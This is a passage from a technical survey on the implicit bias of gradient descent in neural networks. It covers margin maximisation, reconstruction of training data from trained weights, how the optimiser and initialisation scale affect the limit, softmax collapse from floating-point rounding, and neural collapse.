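The examples with the smallest outputs dominate the loss, so for the exponential loss, log(1/loss) is close to the smallest output. With N examples, log(1/loss) is at most log N below the smallest output. For the two-example classifier with weights (1, 2), the smoothed margin is 2.10 and the normalised margin is 2.24. Doubling the weights raises the smoothed margin to 2.21 and leaves the normalised margin unchanged.

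The smoothed margin never decreases. To show this, Lyu and Li split the velocity of the weights into an outward speed v, directly away from the origin, and a sideways speed u, which changes their direction. Homogeneity links the outward speed to the loss, and it follows that

d/dt log(smoothed margin) ≥ L u² / (v‖θ‖).

The right side is positive whenever the direction is changing. But the smoothed margin cannot exceed the largest possible normalised margin, so for long stretches the direction must change very little compared with the growth of the weights. Lyu and Li deduce that every limit point of the direction is the direction of a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem. They also show that the loss goes to zero and the norm grows like (log t)^(1/L).

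This leaves open whether the direction converges. Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function for which it circles forever, but Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2020 that it converges for networks built from the usual operations.

The normalised margin of a linear classifier is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest training example, but for a fully connected ReLU network, the margin in the theorem is only a lower bound on that distance.

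### A KKT point that is not a maximum

The argument that a KKT point is optimal for a linear classifier does not carry over to a ReLU network, because the network's constraints are not convex. Vardi compares a KKT point to a point where the gradient of an ordinary function is zero.

*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2022) gives an example with two ReLU neurons, v₁max(0, w₁·x) + v₂max(0, w₂·x). The inputs are (1, 0.25) and (−1, 0.25), both with label +1. Suppose neuron 1 starts active on both inputs with v₁ positive, and neuron 2 starts inactive on both. Neuron 2 then receives no gradient and never moves. Neuron 1 must classify both examples alone, and its weight vector converges to the direction (0, 1), halfway between them. Scaled to give an output of 1 on each input, the limit is w₁ = (0, 2) and v₁ = 2, with zero weights for neuron 2. Its squared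 norm is 8, whereas a network with one neuron for each example can give the same outputs with a squared norm of 3.88.

The limit is not even a local optimum. Changing w₁ to (a, 2 − 4a) for a small positive a keeps the output on (1, 0.25) at 1 and lowers the output on (−1, 0.25) to 1 − 4a. This change reduces the squared norm by about 16a, and using neuron 2 to restore the missing 4a adds back only about 7.8a. With a = 0.01, the total squared norm falls from 8 to 7.92.

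The normalised margin at the limit is 0.125, although the network could reach at least 0.258. Lyu and Li's theorem guarantees that the smoothed margin would still rise throughout the later part of such a run, so a rising margin is not evidence that training is approaching the maximum. The achievable margin can exceed the limit by an arbitrarily large factor. If the second coordinate of both inputs is 0.01 instead of 0.25, the two squared norms are 200 and just under 4.

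This particular failure is rare. When the starting weights point in random directions, about 0.6% of starts meet the condition, and a wide network would almost always contain neurons active on only one of the inputs. But the result does not require inactive neurons. Vardi and colleagues constructed a case with four neurons, all with nonzero weights in the limit, where the limit is again not a local optimum.

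They worked out what one can guarantee about the limit of gradient flow for several kinds of network:

| Network | Linear | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, any depth | Global optimum | May not be a local optimum |
| Two layers, no shared weights, no hidden neuron with zero weights in the limit | Global optimum | May not be a local optimum |
| Two layers, no shared weights, every hidden neuron has a nonzero pre-activation on every example in the limit | Global optimum | Local optimum, may not be global |
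| Two layers with shared weights, as in a convolution | May not be a local optimum | May not be a local optimum |
| Diagonal, three or more layers | May not be a local optimum | May not be a local optimum |

The diagonal example in the first section also comes from their paper. Its network has only two layers, but one neuron has zero weights, so the guarantee for two-layer linear networks does not cover it.

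A weaker property holds for linear networks of any depth. Each layer's weights give the largest possible margin when the other layers are held fixed, so increasing the margin requires changing at least two layers at once. Even this weaker property can fail in ReLU networks.

### Recovering training images from the weights

The KKT conditions make a prediction about trained weights that an experiment can examine. In symbols, the condition on the weight vector from the first section is

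θ = Σ λ_i y_i ∇Φ(θ; x_i),

where Φ is the network's output, the gradient is with respect to the weights, y_i is the label and λ_i is a non-negative coefficient. The coefficient is zero unless the example is on the margin, meaning that it has the smallest output.

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, searched for inputs and coefficients that satisfy this equation, given only a trained network's weights. If the search finds actual training images, the weights must contain information about those images in roughly the form the equation describes.

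The experiments used ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, trained on 500 images, either CIFAR-10 pictures of animals and vehicles or handwritten digits labelled odd or even. To stay close to the theory, the networks had no bias terms except in the first layer and were trained with full-batch gradient descent for a million epochs. The first layer was also initialized at a very small scale, with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁴. For CIFAR-10, the network has about 4.1 million weights, each of which gives one equation, and a search with 1,000 candidate images has about 3.1 million unknowns.

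The search recovered dozens of training images with only slight noise. Simpler methods did much worse. Looking for inputs that maximise or minimise the network's output produced blurry class averages, and at most three or four of the first layer's weight vectors resembled a training image. The images that the search recovered well were on the margin, as the theory predicts.

That last observation is the most specific evidence for the KKT conditions, because the equation can approximately hold even when the conditions don't. Gradient flow always moves the weights by a combination of the vectors y_i∇Φ(θ; x_i) with positive coefficients. If the starting weights are negligible and these gradients keep roughly the same directions late in training, the final weights approximately satisfy the equation even if examples away from the margin contribute.

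This may explain why recovery also worked outside the theorem's conditions. Haim and colleagues recovered images from a network with bias terms in all its hidden layers and from one trained on batches of 50 images. The recoveries were about as good after 10,000 epochs as after a million, even though the digit network still misclassified some training images at 10,000. With a standard initialization scale, recovery quality fell, and they showed results only for training sets of 10 and 50 images.

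The experiment's design also made success more likely. Haim and colleagues ran the search 100 times with different settings, which produced 100,000 candidates, and used the known training images to pick out the best matches. They also penalised pixel values outside the valid range. They said they could not explain why the search found real training images, since the solution is not guaranteed to be unique.

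### Many datasets satisfy the same equation

Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Reconstruction*, showed that the reconstructed images depend heavily on where the search starts. They applied a later version of the method to a network trained on one part of CIFAR-10, using images from another part as starting points. Most of the results resembled these starting images, and the method recovered only one training image. Someone without the training set could not have told which of the realistic images were training images.

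*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that the solution is not unique for two-layer ReLU networks. As long as a change to the input does not switch any neuron on or off, the gradient ∇Φ changes linearly with the input. An image x with coefficient λ therefore contributes the same as two images, x + z and x − z, with coefficient λ/2 each. Two images with the same label and the same active neurons can also merge into a weighted average.

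The split images can be arbitrarily far from the original if the training inputs do not span the whole input space. At a KKT point, each neuron's weight vector is a linear combination of training inputs. If z is perpendicular to all the training inputs, adding it to an image changes no pre-activation, however long z is. The new images therefore have the same output as the original and are also on the margin. The condition is easy to meet, since 500 images with 3,072 pixel values each leave at least 2,572 independent directions for z.

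In one experiment, Refael and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 500 random points of length 1 in 784 dimensions and started the search at different distances from the origin. All the runs ended with nearly the same objective value, between 330 and 332, but the recovered points were farther from the training data when the starting distance was less accurate. The objective value therefore could not be used to tell good recoveries from bad ones in these runs. An exact solution would have a value of zero, so the runs may not have reached the alternative datasets in the proof.

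They also repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Haim and colleagues after adding a constant to every pixel of the training images, without adjusting the search for this shift. With a shift of 0.5, the results only vaguely resembled a few training images, and with a shift of 5 the search failed completely. Many results looked like averages of several images, as merging would produce.

Failing to recover the training data from the weights is no evidence against the KKT conditions, because the weights may satisfy the equation for many other datasets as well as the true one. Successful recovery depends partly on knowing what the data look like.

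The activation function also affects uniqueness. In *Data Reconstruction*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed that in a two-layer linear network the KKT equations determine only the sum of λ_i y_i x_i, so they cannot identify individual inputs. They cannot do so with squared activations either. With cubes or higher powers, the equations almost always determine the margin examples if the examples are linearly independent and have length 1, and the network is wide enough. The theorem does not cover ReLU, and for cubes it requires a width of at least d(d + 1)/2 for inputs of dimension d, which is about 4.7 million neurons for CIFAR-10 images.

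A researcher who has the training set can run a more direct check, without reconstructing any images, by putting the true images into the equation, solving for the non-negative coefficients (a convex problem), and measuring how much of θ remains unexplained. *ImpMIA* (2025) uses a related idea to identify which candidate images a network was trained on, by looking for those that best satisfy the KKT conditions. It also notes that reconstruction has so far worked only for training sets of up to a few thousand examples, and mostly for simple fully connected networks.

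### Networks that are not homogeneous

Skip connections and many activation functions make a network non-homogeneous. Lyu and Li saw the normalised margin rise in a convolutional network with bias terms, but their theorem did not cover that network. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to nearly homogeneous networks, in which the part of the output that breaks homogeneity grows more slowly than the leading part.

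For example, let the output be v·(x + σ(Wx)), where σ is the ReLU and the first x is a skip connection. Multiplying all the weights by 1,000 multiplies v·x by 1,000 but v·σ(Wx) by a million. As the weights grow without bound, only v·σ(Wx) matters.

Cai and colleagues proved that, for the exponential loss, a modified margin increases, the direction of the weights converges, and the limit is a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem for the leading part alone. The loss must first fall below a threshold that depends on the size of the remaining terms. The skip connection therefore doesn't affect the limiting problem, but it still matters in any realistic run because its relative size shrinks so slowly. In the example, the norm of the weights grows like √(log t), so the relative size of v·x shrinks like 1/√(log t). Halving that relative size requires raising t to the fourth power, for instance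 from 10⁴ to 10¹⁶.

### The optimiser changes the margin

All these results concern gradient descent or gradient flow, but many large networks are trained with Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. Soudry and colleagues compared the methods on a small two-dimensional dataset. Gradient descent approached the largest l2 margin, with or without momentum, but Adam's weights still pointed in a different direction after two million epochs.

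*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the general family of steepest descent methods, which measure step length in a chosen norm. In homogeneous networks, such a method increases the margin relative to that norm, and the limit points of the parameters' direction are KKT points of the corresponding margin-maximization problem.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends this to methods with momentum. Adam tends towards the l∞ margin, in which the network's output margin is divided by a power of the largest absolute weight. Muon, a newer optimiser that sets all the singular values of each update matrix to 1, tends towards a margin based on the largest singular value in any layer. The proofs assume that the step size decays and that the weights converge in direction with a positive margin. They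 also require a smooth network, which excludes ReLU but allows ReLU raised to a power above 1.

The choice of norm can change the classifier's predictions. For the inputs (1, 2) and (0, 3) from the start of this section, the l2 margin is largest in the direction (1, 2), the l∞ margin in the direction (1, 1), and the l1 margin, which coordinate descent maximizes, in the direction (0, 1). A new input (3, −2) gets the label −1 from (1, 2) and +1 from (1, 1).

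For Adam, the prediction also depends on the small constant that implementations add to the denominator to avoid division by zero. As the loss goes to zero, the gradients eventually become much smaller than this constant, and Adam then behaves like gradient descent. An earlier analysis that included the constant, which Gronich and Vardi cite, therefore found a tendency towards the l2 margin. They leave the constant out because it is usually negligible throughout a real training run.

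## How small the loss must become before the limit theorems apply

The margin theorems describe the solution in the limit of infinite training. A real run stops at some positive loss, when its solution can still be far from that limit. For diagonal linear networks, one can calculate this distance, which depends on the loss function, the depth and the size of the starting weights.

### Square loss: the starting weights decide

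With the square loss, the difference-of-squares model started at α finds the perfect fit with the smallest Q_α, the function that Woodworth and colleagues derived. Q_α approaches the l1 norm as α shrinks much more slowly than it approaches the squared l2 norm as α grows. Each weight w contributes α²q(w/α²) to Q_α, where

q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, which gives the l2 norm. When α is small, z is large, and the contribution of w is close to

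|w| (log(1/α²) + log|w| − 1).

Without the log|w| term, this would be a multiple of |w|, as in the l1 norm. The distortion from that term becomes negligible only when log(1/α²) is large. That logarithm is about 9 for α = 0.01 and 46 for α = 10⁻¹⁰, so making the starting weights 100 million times smaller reduces the relative distortion only about fivefold.

Woodworth and colleagues' bounds have the same imbalance. Suppose a model has 100 weights, and the smallest l1 norm and the smallest l2 norm of any perfect fit are both 1. An initialization scale of α = 7 is enough to bring the squared l2 norm within 10% of its minimum, while the corresponding guarantee for the l1 norm requires α below 10⁻⁴³⁴. The l1 condition is sufficient but not necessary, and on many datasets the fit converges much faster as α shrinks, at the rate that Matt and Stöger found. But the analysis indicates that some datasets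 need an exponentially small α.

With three or more layers, the two limits are the same, but α only has to be polynomially small. A smaller α lengthens the wait before the network begins to fit its data, because tiny weights barely move. Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, find that this wait is proportional to log(1/α) for two layers. For three layers, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, derive a wait proportional to 1/α. Reducing α from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ doubles the wait with two layers and multiplies it by 1,000 with three. Nishiyama and Imaizumi also found that, in two-layer networks, a smaller α slows the final approach to zero loss.

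Zhao and colleagues also showed that deep networks minimise the plain l1 norm only from special starting weights. When the layers start with different weights, the limit minimises a modified l1 norm, with separate penalties for positive and negative values of each coordinate. These penalties depend on the relative sizes of the starting weights, so shrinking all the weights together does not make them equal. Comparing a randomly initialised deep diagonal network with the least-l1 fit would therefore test the wrong prediction.

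A small training error does not show that a run has nearly reached its limit. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (Kur, Rugina and colleagues, 2026) studies regression with an explicit penalty. With an l1 penalty, a sparse target and no noise, the error in the recovered weights changes much faster than the training error as the fit becomes exact. In the paper's experiments with two-layer diagonal networks, the late improvement was larger for sparser targets and for initializations with a stronger bias toward sparsity.

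### Exponential loss: the final loss matters too

With the exponential loss, the starting scale generally does not change which margin problem describes the limit, but it determines how long the network takes to get there. The input (1, 2) with label +1 shows this exactly. Train the difference-of-squares model on it, with all four numbers starting at α. The formulas for w₁ and w₂ from the first section still hold, but s now grows without bound, because the loss never reaches zero. Dividing one formula by the other gives

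w₂/w₁ = exp(2s) + exp(−2s).

This ratio starts at 2, where the weights point in the direction (1, 2), which has the largest l2 margin. It then grows to infinity, and the weights turn towards (0, 1), which has the largest l1 margin. The output w₁ + 2w₂ is equal to log(1/ε), where ε is the loss. Writing R for the ratio,

log(1/ε) = α² (2R + 1) √(R² − 4).

The table shows the loss at which the network reaches three values of the ratio:

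| w₂/w₁ | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.86 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶⁸⁰ |
| 10 | 0.13 | 10⁻⁸⁹ | 10⁻⁸⁹⁰⁰ |
| 100 | 10⁻⁸⁷ | 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰ | 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ |

At a ratio of 10, the l1 norm is within 5% of the smallest possible for the same output. The network started at 0.1 reaches that ratio almost immediately. The one started at 10 is still within about half a degree of the direction (1, 2) when its loss has fallen to 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

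The formula also shows why the order of the two limits matters. The ratio tends to 2 as α goes to infinity with ε fixed, and to infinity as ε goes to zero with α fixed. Taking α to infinity first and then ε to zero gives the l2 direction, and the opposite order gives the l1 direction. If both change together so that log(1/ε)/α² stays constant, the ratio stays fixed between these extremes.

Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, proved a general version for diagonal networks of depth D, in which each weight has the form u^D − v^D and every u and v starts at α. They let α go to infinity and stopped each run at a loss ε that shrinks as α grows. The network leaves the kernel regime at

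ε = exp(−Θ(α^D)),

which means that log(1/ε) lies between two constant multiples of α^D. There are three cases:

- If log(1/ε) grows more slowly than α^D, the network ends in the direction with the largest l2 margin.
- If log(1/ε) is close to α^D/μ for a fixed number μ, the network minimises a version of Q with μ in place of the starting scale, while keeping every output at least 1.
- If log(1/ε) grows faster than α^D, the network ends in the direction with the largest l1 margin.

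The last two results also require examples that do not end up on the margin to stay clearly away from it throughout the later part of training.

The boundary arises because the network's outputs must grow to about log(1/ε) to reach loss ε. If log(1/ε) is much smaller than α^D, each weight needs to change by only a small fraction of its size, and the network keeps behaving like its linear approximation at initialization. As the loss keeps falling, the outputs eventually outgrow any fixed α^D. With the square loss, by contrast, the targets are finite, so a large enough α keeps the network in the kernel regime for the whole run, and the order of the limits does not matter.

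With the constants set to 1, a three-layer network reaches the boundary at the following losses:

| α | exp(−α³) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 6 | 10⁻⁹⁴ |

Doubling α from 3 to 6 multiplies the exponent by eight. Under gradient flow, the loss falls only slightly faster than 1/t, so the network started at α = 6 would need roughly 10⁹⁰ units of time to reach the boundary, where it would only be starting to leave the l2 direction.

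### Simulations at extreme losses

Moroshko and colleagues simulated networks with three weights on datasets of three points. They divided each gradient by the loss, which keeps the steps from shrinking as the loss falls. On a dataset that meets the extra condition, a two-layer network started at α = 100 first went to the l2 direction, then followed the directions that minimise Q for smaller and smaller μ, and ended at the l1 direction. It did not move noticeably away from the l2 direction until the loss reached about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰. Coming close to the l1 direction required a loss with more than four million zeros after the decimal point. With α = 1, coming equally close still required a loss of about 10⁻⁴³⁴.

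When networks had the same α^D, set to 0.1 or 1, those with 3 and 10 layers approached the l1 direction at larger losses than those with two layers. This comparison used a dataset on which every depth has the same limit. In general, the limit for three or more layers is only a stationary point of a margin problem that uses the l_{2/D} quasi-norm. With the square loss, the same networks tend to the solution with the smallest l1 norm from equal starting weights, whatever their depth, so changing the loss can change which norm determines the limit.

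When the examples on the margin changed during training, the runs left the predicted path. On one such dataset, a two-layer network left the path at about μ = 0.04, even for very large α. Moroshko and colleagues left open whether an even larger α would keep it on the path. Three-layer networks with large α first followed the path and then turned toward the l_{2/3} direction, while the path continued to the l1 direction. On another dataset, three-layer networks with small α ended at a local optimum, so reducing the starting weights does not guarantee the best margin.

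### What an ordinary run can refute

A three-layer diagonal network started at α = 6 should not leave the l2 direction until its loss is around 10⁻⁹⁴. If it still points in that direction at a loss of 10⁻¹⁰, this does not contradict the theorem about its limit, but it is evidence against using the theorem to explain what networks trained to a loss of 10⁻¹⁰ have learned. Similarly, the dependence on the starting point in Yun and colleagues' runs shows that the limiting rule does not describe those runs, though the rule may still hold in the limit.

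Other predictions can be shown wrong at ordinary losses. The rule based on Q and μ predicts a direction for each combination of α and ε, so an experimenter can run several values of α while keeping log(1/ε)/α^D constant. If the extra condition holds and the directions do not approach the predicted one as α grows, that is evidence against the rule. Moroshko and colleagues ran this comparison on the dataset that meets the condition, and the directions converged to the predicted ones.

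Part of the margin theorem for homogeneous networks also applies as soon as the loss falls below the theorem's threshold. From then on, a clear fall in the smoothed margin in an accurate simulation of gradient flow would count against the theorem. The theorem sets no time limit for convergence to a KKT point, so a single run that has not come close to one cannot refute that part.

### Training to a loss of 10⁻⁸⁸²

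Lyu and Li trained two versions of a convolutional network with four trained layers on MNIST, one with bias terms in every layer and one with bias terms only in the first. The second version is homogeneous in its weights. They used stochastic gradient descent with batches of 100 images and no momentum, and computed the normalised margin by dividing the margin by the product of the layers' weight norms.

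With a constant step size of 0.01, the networks fitted all the training images after about 100 epochs. After 10,000 epochs, the normalised margin was only about 0.00018. The gradient shrinks with the loss, so a constant step size moves the weights less and less.

The second schedule set the step size to a relative rate divided by the previous epoch's loss. If the loss fell during an epoch, the relative rate increased by about 15%. Otherwise, it decreased by about 7% and the epoch ran again. The networks now fitted the training images after about 20 epochs. For the homogeneous network, Lyu and Li recorded:

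| Epoch | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000095 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

The final margin was more than six times that of the constant-step run and was still rising. At a loss of 10⁻¹⁰, which most experimenters would regard as complete convergence, the margin was less than 5% of its final value. Even at 10⁻¹²⁰, it was less than 40%. The margin grew as predicted, but the runs do not show its limit or how close the weights came to a KKT point. The larger margin did not improve test accuracy. It did make the network more robust, in that an image had to be altered more before its classification changed, but most of this gain came before the loss reached 10⁻¹²⁰.

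Lyu and Li handled such small losses by storing the logarithm of the loss. In each epoch, they computed the loss relative to the previous epoch's, a number of ordinary size. They calculated the differences between the network's outputs in 32-bit arithmetic and converted them to 64-bit. When every example in a batch had a margin above 30, they replaced log(1 + x) with x, which is almost exact for such small x. The program only had to handle the product of the step size and the gradient, because the enormous step size cancels the tiny gradient.

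### Where standard arithmetic fails

Ordinary training code breaks down at losses much larger than those at which the limit theorems apply. A classifier with several classes outputs one number per class, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. Let m be the correct class's logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the other logits' exponentials. The correct class then has probability 1/(1 + exp(−m)), and the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−m)).

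A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so adding anything smaller than 2⁻²⁴ to 1 gives exactly 1. exp(−m) falls below this threshold when m exceeds 24 log 2, or about 16.6. The computed probability is then 1 and the computed loss is 0, although the true loss is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The gradient for the correct logit, which is the probability minus 1, also becomes 0. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives the corresponding limits as 5.5 for the 16-bit format bfloat16 and 36.7 for 64-bit numbers.

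The rest of the gradient is still accurate, because 32-bit arithmetic can represent numbers as small as about 10⁻³⁸ if it does not add them to 1. For logits of 9, −9 and −9, with the first class correct, the exact gradients are about −3.0 × 10⁻⁸, 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Standard functions return 0 for the first and accurate values for the other two, so the results sum to about 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ instead of zero.

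At the boundary of the kernel regime, log(1/ε) is about α^D, so these limits also set a maximum starting scale α. With the constants again set to 1, a three-layer diagonal network trained with standard softmax code can reach the boundary only if α is below about 2.6 in 32-bit arithmetic or 3.3 in 64-bit arithmetic.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, named this failure softmax collapse. They measured its effects on grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but predicts well on new data only much later. They trained a small ReLU network to add numbers modulo 113, without weight decay, and counted the affected examples at every epoch. Test accuracy stopped improving when collapse began, which happened earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic. With only 40% of all number pairs in the training set, collapse began before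 test accuracy had improved at all. When they artificially set the correct class's gradient to zero, progress stopped in much the same way, which supports collapse as the cause.

Collapse happens early because, once a network has fitted its data, scaling up its weights lowers the loss without changing any prediction. Prieto and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 between the output layers' updates and this scaling direction. They point out that collapse can stop the margin maximisation that Lyu and Li proved.

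"Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability" describes several remedies for softmax collapse, in which rounding makes the loss exactly zero. Computing softmax in 64-bit arithmetic delays collapse without changing the training problem. StableMax replaces the exponential with x + 1 for positive x and 1/(1 − x) for negative x, and it produced grokking without weight decay. But with two classes and logits x and −x, the loss falls only like 1/x², so the margin theorem, which requires an exponential tail, no longer applies. Another remedy removes the part of the gradient that points along the weights. Under gradient flow, this would keep the weight norm constant, so the loss could not go to zero. Weight decay also prevents collapse, but it adds an explicit penalty. The last three remedies can improve generalisation, but a run that uses any of them no longer tests the original prediction.

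Barron and colleagues' correction leaves the loss unchanged but computes exp(−m) separately and uses −exp(−m)/(1 + exp(−m)) as the gradient for the correct logit. This gradient stays accurate in 32-bit arithmetic up to an m of about 88. In one arithmetic task without weight decay, test accuracy fell from 61% to 23% with the standard code after m reached 16.6, but rose to 85% with the corrected code. Accurate arithmetic does not always bring a run closer to the limit. With weight decay and the Adam optimiser's usual settings, m levelled off near 18.

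Rounding error can also be mistaken for a property of training. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, studied long runs in which the loss repeatedly jumps up after staying near zero, which earlier work had mostly attributed to the optimiser. The jumps disappeared when they computed the loss, and nothing else, in 64-bit arithmetic. Because the rounded gradients no longer sum to zero, the average of the last layer's weights drifts, and this drift and the average feature reinforce each other. When they removed this effect, the weights grew much less. A weight norm that grows faster than the theory's logarithmic rate may therefore be the result of rounding error and not evidence against the theory.

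Rounding error can also produce false evidence of a bias toward large margins. In 2024, Humayun and colleagues reported that networks suddenly become robust to adversarial attacks, small changes to an input designed to cause a misclassification, long after they have fitted their data. Prieto and colleagues considered this consistent with a large-margin bias. But van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026), in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, showed that the standard attack often failed because it follows the gradient of the loss, which collapse had made uninformative. In their cross-entropy runs on 1,000 MNIST images, the delayed robustness appeared in 32-bit arithmetic but not in 64-bit. An attack that first scaled down the logits succeeded far more often, although some robustness remained in the 32-bit network.

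In ResNet-18, 64-bit arithmetic only delayed the effect, because the logits eventually grew too large for that format too. The scaled attack left the network with almost no robustness in either format. An experimenter whose only control was 64-bit arithmetic would have mistaken the effect for a real one.

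## Neural collapse: a linear model of cross-entropy training and what small experiments missed

Classifiers that train on cross-entropy long after they have fitted their data often end up with a very regular last layer. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this pattern in 2020 and named it neural collapse. It is unrelated to softmax collapse, the rounding failure in the previous section. The pattern concerns the features, the numbers that enter the last weight matrix, and has three main parts:

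- All training examples of a class have the same features.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, have equal lengths and are as far apart in angle as possible. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(K−1). Three classes form an equilateral triangle and four a regular tetrahedron.
- The rows of the last weight matrix point in the same directions as the class means.

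The loss does not require this symmetry, since many other arrangements also drive it to zero.

### Free features

Most theory of neural collapse uses the unconstrained features model. This model treats the layers before the last one as flexible enough to produce any features, so it replaces them with a matrix H of free numbers, one column for each training example. Training adjusts H together with the last weight matrix W, and the logits are the entries of Z = WH.

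This model is a two-layer linear network. The input for example j is the basis vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The first layer, H, maps this input to column j of H, and the second layer, W, maps that column to the logits. Because the inputs are perpendicular, they contain no information about which examples are alike. The model can therefore describe training but not generalisation.

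In 2022, Ji, Lu and colleagues applied Lyu and Li's margin theorem to the model trained with cross-entropy and no weight decay. They showed that the direction of the weights converges to a KKT point of a maximum-margin problem whose global optima are the collapsed solutions. The problem's other critical points are all saddles, but a run can converge to a saddle, so the result did not establish that training reaches collapse.

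### A start that softmax preserves

Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, proved that it does from a special start, which they call Hadamard initialization. With four classes and one example of each, the logit matrix starts with this pattern:

```
p  q  r  s
q  p  s  r
r  s  p  q
s  r  q  p
```

Each column contains the logits of one example, and p is the logit of its correct class. All the columns contain the same four numbers, so softmax divides every exponential by the same sum and preserves the pattern. Every matrix with this pattern has the eigenvectors (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), which are the columns of a Hadamard matrix. If W and H start with matching singular vectors, training changes only their singular values. A doubling rule extends the construction to any higher power of two.

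The first eigenvector adds the same number to all the logits of an example, which doesn't affect softmax. This leaves K − 1 singular values of Z, a₁ to a_{K−1}. After a rescaling of the a's and of time, they follow

da_i/dt = a_i Σ_j Ψ_ij exp(−m_j) / (1 + Σ_j exp(−m_j)), where m_j = Σ_i Ψ_ji a_i.

The m_j are the margins by which the correct logit exceeds the others. Every Ψ_ij is 0 or 2, and each singular value contributes to K/2 of the margins. With four classes, the margins are 2(a₁ + a₃), 2(a₂ + a₃) and 2(a₁ + a₂). The solution is collapsed when all the aᵢ are equal.

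Collapse has competitors. A singular value that starts at zero stays there, so a run from (1, 1, 0) never leaves the low-rank solutions, even though it classifies every example correctly and its loss goes to zero. The proof has to show that a run with positive singular values does not approach such a solution in the limit. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from equal shares to the actual shares of the singular values in their sum, which here equals

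log(arithmetic mean of the a's / geometric mean of the a's).

This is zero when the a's are equal, and it goes to infinity if the share of any of them goes to zero. Its rate of change is a positive factor times the sum over all pairs of

(m_i − m_j)(exp(−m_i) − exp(−m_j)).

The two differences never have the same sign, so no term is positive. The divergence therefore falls until all the margins are equal, which happens only when the singular values are equal.

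The theorem covers gradient flow without weight decay in the two-layer model. The number of classes must be a power of two, and all classes must have the same number of examples. W and H must start with the Hadamard singular vectors and with equal, positive singular values, except for the one singular value that has no effect. The theorem does not cover random initialization or networks whose features depend on real inputs.

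### Distances that can grow on the way to collapse

In earlier experiments, the model approached collapse steadily. Garrod and colleagues found that whether it does so depends on the number of classes and on how one measures distance from collapse. One natural measure, M, is half the squared Euclidean distance between the singular values' shares of their sum and equal shares. They proved that M always falls with two or four classes but can rise from some initializations with eight or more.

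Their main example has eight classes and starts with singular values (1, 1, 1, 1, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001). The smallest of the seven margins depends only on the fourth singular value and the three tiny ones. This margin dominates the gradient, so the fourth singular value grows faster than the first three. The run moves towards the direction (1, 1, 1, 2, 0, 0, 0), which has the largest margin possible when the last three values are zero. The smallest margin divided by the sum of the singular values is 0.5 when the first four values are equal and the rest are zero, 0.8 for this direction and 1.14 for collapse. Meanwhile, M rises from 0.054 towards 0.069, although the run must eventually reach collapse.

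With four classes, M cannot rise in this way, because the best low-rank directions have equal nonzero singular values. The ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest always falls with up to eight classes but not with 16, so tests with two, four and eight classes would have wrongly suggested that it always falls. In the counterexample for 16 classes, the logarithm of the ratio grows at a rate of only 1.8 × 10⁻¹³, which is too slow to see on an ordinary plot.

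Starting from small random weights also makes the exceptions hard to find. Garrod and colleagues proved that training brings the logit matrix close to the collapsed shape while the weights are still tiny, and that the match is closer in wider networks. They also proved that M falls once it is below a threshold that depends on the number of classes and the size of the logits. A typical run therefore avoids the region where M can rise, so repeating it with more random seeds would probably not reveal the exceptions.

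In their simulations from small random starts, M fell steadily with 4 classes and almost steadily with 8 and 16, but the KL divergence oscillated early in training. The theorem assumes fixed singular vectors, and these were still turning, so the oscillation doesn't contradict it. M improves as the singular vectors align, but the KL divergence depends only on the singular values. An experimenter who plotted the KL divergence from a random start might wrongly conclude that the theorem was false. The match between random and Hadamard starts worsened as the number of classes grew.

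### Square loss and cross-entropy

With the square loss and suitably aligned starting weights, each singular value grows independently along an S-shaped curve, whereas cross-entropy couples the singular values through the margins. The two losses give the same form of equation only while the logits are small, when each singular value approximately follows da_i/dt = a_i(1 − a_i). If one trains the logits directly instead of the product WH, the singular values stay coupled but M always falls, so M can rise only because of the second layer.

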